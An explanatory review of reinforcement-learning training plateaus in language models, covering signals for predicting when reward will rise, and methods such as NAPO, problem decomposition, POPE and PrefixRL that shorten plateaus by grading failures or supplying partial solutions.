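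Verma describes a run, combining several methods of stabilising training, that an entropy-based rule stopped by mistake. After it was resumed, the run achieved the best validation result in its comparison. Verma concludes that, once training is stable, developers should base stopping rules on validation performance, since falling entropy can mean that a model is becoming more consistent rather than collapsing. On a near-zero plateau, however, validation performance can't show that stopping would be a mistake, because a model that solves almost none of its training problems will solve almost no new ones either.

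## Can a plateau that will end be recognised or shortened?

Nobody has yet shown a reliable way to tell from the plateau alone whether a large language model's reward is about to rise sharply. Researchers have had more success shortening the plateau, mostly by giving the model part of a solution to start from.

### Uncertain openings in failed attempts

In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues looked for early signs that a model would soon solve a given problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 1,024 mathematics problems for ten consecutive steps, with eight attempts per problem at each step. For each problem, they recorded the time to first success, which is the first training step at which at least one attempt was right. They compared the failed attempts on problems the model soon solved with those on problems it didn't.

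They also replayed training from the checkpoint where first successes were most common. The replays had the same weights, optimizer state, data order and settings, and differed only in the random sampling of attempts.

The model was more uncertain near the start of its failed attempts on problems it would soon solve than on problems that stayed unsolved, where it committed itself earlier. Later in the response, the two groups looked similar.

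To put a number on this, Zhu and colleagues start from the entropy of the model's choice at each token, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each candidate (they use the 20 likeliest). The exponential of H is the perplexity, roughly the number of options the model is choosing between. It is 4 if four tokens are equally likely and 1 if the model is certain. The early-perplexity ratio is then:

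ratio = mean perplexity of the first 20 percent of tokens ÷ mean perplexity of all tokens

In a ten-token response, the first two tokens might have perplexities of 4 and 2, and the other eight 1.5 each. The opening averages 3 and the whole response averages 1.8, so the ratio of opening to whole is 1.67. If the first two tokens had 1.2 each and the rest 1.95, the overall average would still be 1.8, but the ratio would be 0.67. The ratio therefore measures when in the response the model is uncertain rather than its overall uncertainty.

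In the replay with the higher ratios, failed attempts on soon-to-be-solved problems averaged 0.92, against 0.81 in the other. Zhu and colleagues call the first replay the good one because it produced more first successes. Their counts, averaged over three runs, are less clear-cut:

| | Higher-ratio replay | Lower-ratio replay |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems newly solved | 120 | 117.7 |
| Training problems no longer solved | 116 | 102.7 |
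| Validation problems newly solved | 16.7 | 12.0 |
| Validation problems no longer solved | 7.7 | 10.3 |

The higher-ratio replay did better on the validation problems but had a smaller net gain on the training problems, where it gained two more and lost thirteen more.

Almost as many training problems went from solved to unsolved as from unsolved to solved, which suggests that many of these changes were due to chance. A problem counts as solved if any of 64 attempts is right. If the model has a steady 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it fails all 64 about 53 percent of the time, so the problem will often look newly solved or newly lost when the model hasn't changed. The ratio may partly pick out problems that the model could already solve occasionally.

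The signal was weak in a second test on code. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 512 programming problems for five steps and used a similar ratio, based on plain entropy over the first half of each response. The ratio distinguished problems the model would soon solve from the rest with an AUROC of 0.608, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Neither experiment involved a near-zero plateau. The models were earning reward on other problems throughout, and the ten-step window is far shorter than the 450 steps that DELTA's model spent on HAS. The researchers chose the 20 percent cutoff using the same pair of replays in which they report the pattern. They identified the soon-to-be-solved problems afterwards, and they say their summary statistics aren't calibrated predictors of success. Whether the ratio can forecast the take-off of a whole run is untested.

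### What the training log can reveal

The share of groups with mixed rewards is more sensitive to small improvements than average reward is. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, average reward is 0.001, but about 1.6 percent of groups of 16 contain a success. With DELTA's 48 groups per step, that makes about 38 mixed groups in 50 steps. Doubling the success rate would raise the count to about 76, which is too large a difference to be chance. The reward curve would still look flat. At a success rate of 0.01 percent, doubling would raise the count from about 4 to about 8, which could easily be chance.

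Of the signals discussed here, only a count of this kind has predicted take-off. In the key-and-hammer game, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used the expected number of successful groups to forecast how many new runs would succeed. Their models were tiny, and the forecast gave the probability of take-off but not its timing.

Collapse is easier to predict than the end of a plateau. According to Verma, most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve breaks. One is a falling spread of rewards within groups, which means the gradient is about to vanish. On a near-zero plateau the spread is tiny from the first step, so this warning sign would be present throughout, whether or not the run was about to improve.

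*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) tested a rule for predicting collapse in runs that gave agents an extra reward for accurate predictions, which eventually ruined their performance on the task itself. The rule combined falling entropy, near-perfect predictions and near-maximum length. With thresholds set on four collapsed runs, it flagged the other three 73, 53 and 13 steps before they collapsed, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. No comparable test exists for predicting take-off from a plateau.

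One reason may be that a collapse is already under way when it is detected, whereas a take-off may depend on an event that hasn't happened yet. In a small experiment in *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), a model was trained on one hard problem alone. Its reward often stayed at zero until an attempt happened to succeed, and it then learned quickly. If a plateau lasts until a lucky attempt, a developer can at best estimate how likely such an attempt is.

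A rise in per-test reward is not enough to predict a take-off, because DELTA's model earned partial credit on PREPEND as well as HAS.

A more direct check is to sample a checkpoint from the plateau many times. Making 128 attempts at each of 100 problems uses about as many rollouts as 17 of DELTA's training steps. Sampling two checkpoints is better because it can show growth. If the earlier one had 3 successes and the later one 12, the chance of a split that lopsided without real improvement would be under 2 percent. No published study appears to have used this method to predict a take-off, though it would add little compute to any long run.

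Zero successes in such a sample would be weak evidence against a take-off. Qu and colleagues built a training set from problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed on all 128 attempts. When they tested the model on them again, it succeeded on 0.57 percent of attempts. A problem with that success rate has a 48 percent chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning on these problems then raised the success rate to 13.55 percent.

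Forecasting from the reward curve works poorly. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests whether language models can predict how training runs will turn out. On reward curves from reinforcement learning, the best model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method 0.13, where higher is better. Models trained for the task did worse on these runs than a forecast that repeated the last value. On a near-zero plateau, that forecast would predict that reward stays near zero indefinitely. Failing runs weren't reliably identified in advance either.

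### Fast gains that don't generalise

Training dynamics are more informative about the value of a gain once reward has started to rise. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on few examples, wrong labels or rewards derived from the model's own answers. They define saturation as the first step at which reward reaches 99 percent of its maximum in the run.

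Trained on eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B saturated at step 302, after gaining 29.7 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct saturated at step 55, after gaining 10.8 points. Neither gained more than 1.5 points after saturation. As judged by another language model, Llama's correct answers were more likely than Qwen's to come with reasoning that didn't support them, which suggests that Llama had memorised many of the answers.

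The link is partly causal. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama base model on 43,500 problems before reinforcement learning, using either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions. With the traces, reward took longer to saturate, and accuracy on new problems improved more, especially after extra pretraining on mathematics. But the traces changed many things about the model at once, so the experiment can't show that sounder reasoning alone was responsible.

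Developers can't use the saturation step to predict a take-off, because it depends on the highest reward in the run and is known only afterwards. The study also excluded every problem that the model had failed on all 16 attempts. Developers can use the step after reward jumps. If accuracy on new problems hasn't jumped too, the model may have memorised answers, and Rahman and colleagues advise putting further compute into preparing the model rather than into more reinforcement learning.

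### Grading the failures

The least demanding remedy for all-failed groups, which otherwise contribute nothing, is to give the failures different penalties. NAPO (negative-augmented policy optimization), which Zhu and colleagues built on their finding about uncertain openings, leaves groups with a success alone. In the others, it sets each attempt's advantage from its early-perplexity ratio:

advantage = −(ratio − lowest ratio in the group) ÷ (highest ratio − lowest ratio)

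If four failed attempts have ratios of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.6, their advantages are 0, −0.2, −0.4 and −1. Counterintuitively, the penalty is largest for the failures that look closest to success. The reasoning is that a penalty can redirect the model only where it has alternatives. If four continuations are equally likely, penalising one shifts probability to the other three, but the same penalty barely affects a continuation with a probability of 97 percent.

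Zhu and colleagues compared NAPO with GRPO on the same training data and number of rollouts. The table gives the share of problems solved within 256 attempts:

| Test set | Original model | GRPO | NAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Math-Beyond | 39.8% | 33.7% | 35.9% |

Each AIME set has 30 problems, so the gains over GRPO are three problems on one set and two on the other. NAPO's first-attempt accuracy was slightly higher than GRPO's on AIME 2024 and slightly lower on AIME 2025. NAPO also solved more validation problems within the first 50 steps, but GRPO roughly caught up later. This pattern would be expected if NAPO shortened the wait for first successes without raising the level it eventually reached.

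Grading the penalties seems to matter. When every failure in an all-failed group got the same penalty of −0.1, success within 256 attempts on AIME 2024 was 17.5 points lower than with NAPO, and first-attempt accuracy was 20 points lower. The uniform penalty was also much worse than plain GRPO. Chen, Zheng and colleagues had found that uniform penalties on all-failed problems helped, but they trained only on such problems, which may explain the difference.

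These comparisons use one trained model per method. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the results were mixed, including a drop from 20.0 to 13.3 percent on AIME 2025. NAPO adds almost no computing time. But penalties only make unwanted outputs less likely, and Zhu and colleagues expect the method to help less when the model rarely comes near a correct solution, as may happen on a near-zero plateau.

### Splitting a problem into checkable parts

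Another remedy is to find smaller problems whose answers a program can check. Prakash and Buvanesh did this by hand when they added smaller graphs. Huang and colleagues' theory explains why problems of closely spaced difficulty should help.

*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) automates the search. Stronger "teacher" models first solve the hard problem, and the system keeps only solutions with the right final answer. A teacher then splits the problem into subproblems, each with its own answer, and the system splits those again to form a tree.

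At each level, the system tests the split by showing weaker "student" models the subproblems with worked solutions, then giving them the original problem again. If no student does better than before, the teacher tries a new split, with the failed ones as examples of what to avoid.

This test removes splits unrelated to the original difficulty. But it checks whether a student benefits from reading the worked parts, and training on them might have a different effect. The method also discards any problem that no teacher can solve, so it can't help with tasks beyond every available model.

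### Starting partway through a solution

A third possible remedy is to give the model the first steps of a long problem's solution. In the earlier example of a 35-step problem, a model with 80 percent accuracy per step almost never succeeds. Given the first 21 steps, it succeeds on about 4.4 percent of attempts. Given the first 28, it succeeds on 21 percent, and most groups of eight attempts then contain at least one success.

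POPE (privileged on-policy exploration) gives the model the opening of a human-written solution and instructs it to continue. Qu and colleagues look for the shortest opening from which the original model succeeds at least once. Half of the training prompts include an opening, and the other half contain only the problem. The model is never trained to reproduce the human text.

They tested this on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed on all 128 attempts, with and without easier problems in the mixture. The scores below are for the hard training problems, without any help:

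| Training problems | First attempt | First attempt, with POPE | Within 16 attempts | Within 16 attempts, with POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 15.5% | 32.9% | 42.5% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 14.3% | 23.8% | 38.9% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 14.0% | 25.1% | 36.4% |

POPE helped most when the training mixture contained many easy problems. Without POPE, easy problems made the hard ones harder to learn. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving behaviour that already earns reward at the expense of behaviour that doesn't yet. In Huang and colleagues' theory, easy problems help with hard ones, but both require the same skill.

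The experiment with one hard problem is the closest to a plateau. Adding an unrelated easy problem delayed the solution considerably. Adding a closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning according to the paper's text, but slowed it according to a figure caption. Adding the same hard problem with an opening supplied clearly led to an earlier solution.

Skills the model learned on problems with a supplied opening carried over to problems without one, apparently because the model often goes back over earlier steps as it reasons. When Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat or revisit the opening, it did better on problems with an opening and worse on those without.

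Simpler ways of encouraging variety, such as an entropy bonus or looser limits on updates, made the model's output increasingly random without making more of the hard problems solvable. Rewarding success within k attempts, instead of each successful attempt, also gave worse results as k grew. Fine-tuning on the full human solutions left first-attempt accuracy at 2.0 percent, far below what reinforcement learning achieved without those solutions.

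PrefixRL (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, *Reuse your FLOPs*, 2026) needs no human solutions. Setlur also worked on POPE, so the two results aren't fully independent. The researchers chose 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed in all 512 attempts at each, then kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each problem. They took three openings from every solution, each ending at a random point between 40 and 80 percent of the way through, and trained on the resulting 3,000 prompts and the original 1,000.

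The strongest alternative to PrefixRL was to fine-tune on the same correct solutions and then run ordinary reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same training reward with half the compute, including the compute used to find the solutions, and its final reward was over three times as high. On AIME 2025, its first-attempt accuracy rose from 38.2 to 61.3 percent, 12 points above the alternative at equal compute. Openings written by a Qwen model worked about as well for Llama as openings written by Llama itself.

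Even when Setlur and colleagues trained a model only on problems with an opening, its accuracy on problems without one eventually improved. Accuracy rose first at opening lengths near those in training, then at shorter ones. When all the openings were very long, accuracy on problems without an opening improved more slowly, but the gain was measurable after 800 steps. The model also did more than copy the openings. On one problem, many openings relied on a particular theorem, but as training went on the model used that theorem less and turned to an approach it had rarely tried before.

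### What a faster method means for stopping

If a changed method reaches the same ability sooner, a developer can end the first run without losing that ability. Suppose the current method would need 200 hours and a new one would need 100. Switching during the first 100 hours is faster, even if the developer starts again from the original model. During a plateau, nobody knows how long the current method would need, but a developer who switches earlier has less to lose.

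POPE and PrefixRL both started from the original model, so neither study shows whether a checkpoint from a plateau would be a better or worse starting point. The comparisons also don't show that the first run had finished improving. Qu and colleagues' model was still improving on the hard problems when it trained on them alone, so a developer who stopped that run and did nothing else would have lost some further improvement.

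The stopped run may also contain useful material, such as rare correct programs like those DELTA's experience replay reused within a run. Setlur and colleagues suggest also taking openings from attempts in earlier reinforcement learning runs, although their experiments used freshly sampled solutions. A saved checkpoint doesn't include the successful attempts, and saving them takes far fewer resources than generating them again.

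When a run has produced no successes, the start of a solution has to come from another source. GPT-5 did well on puzzles of similar difficulty to PREPEND, so its programs could have supplied the first few nodes for Qwen3-4B-Instruct to build on. No published run appears to have tried this, so it is still unknown whether the smaller model was unable to learn PREPEND by any method or only by the one used.
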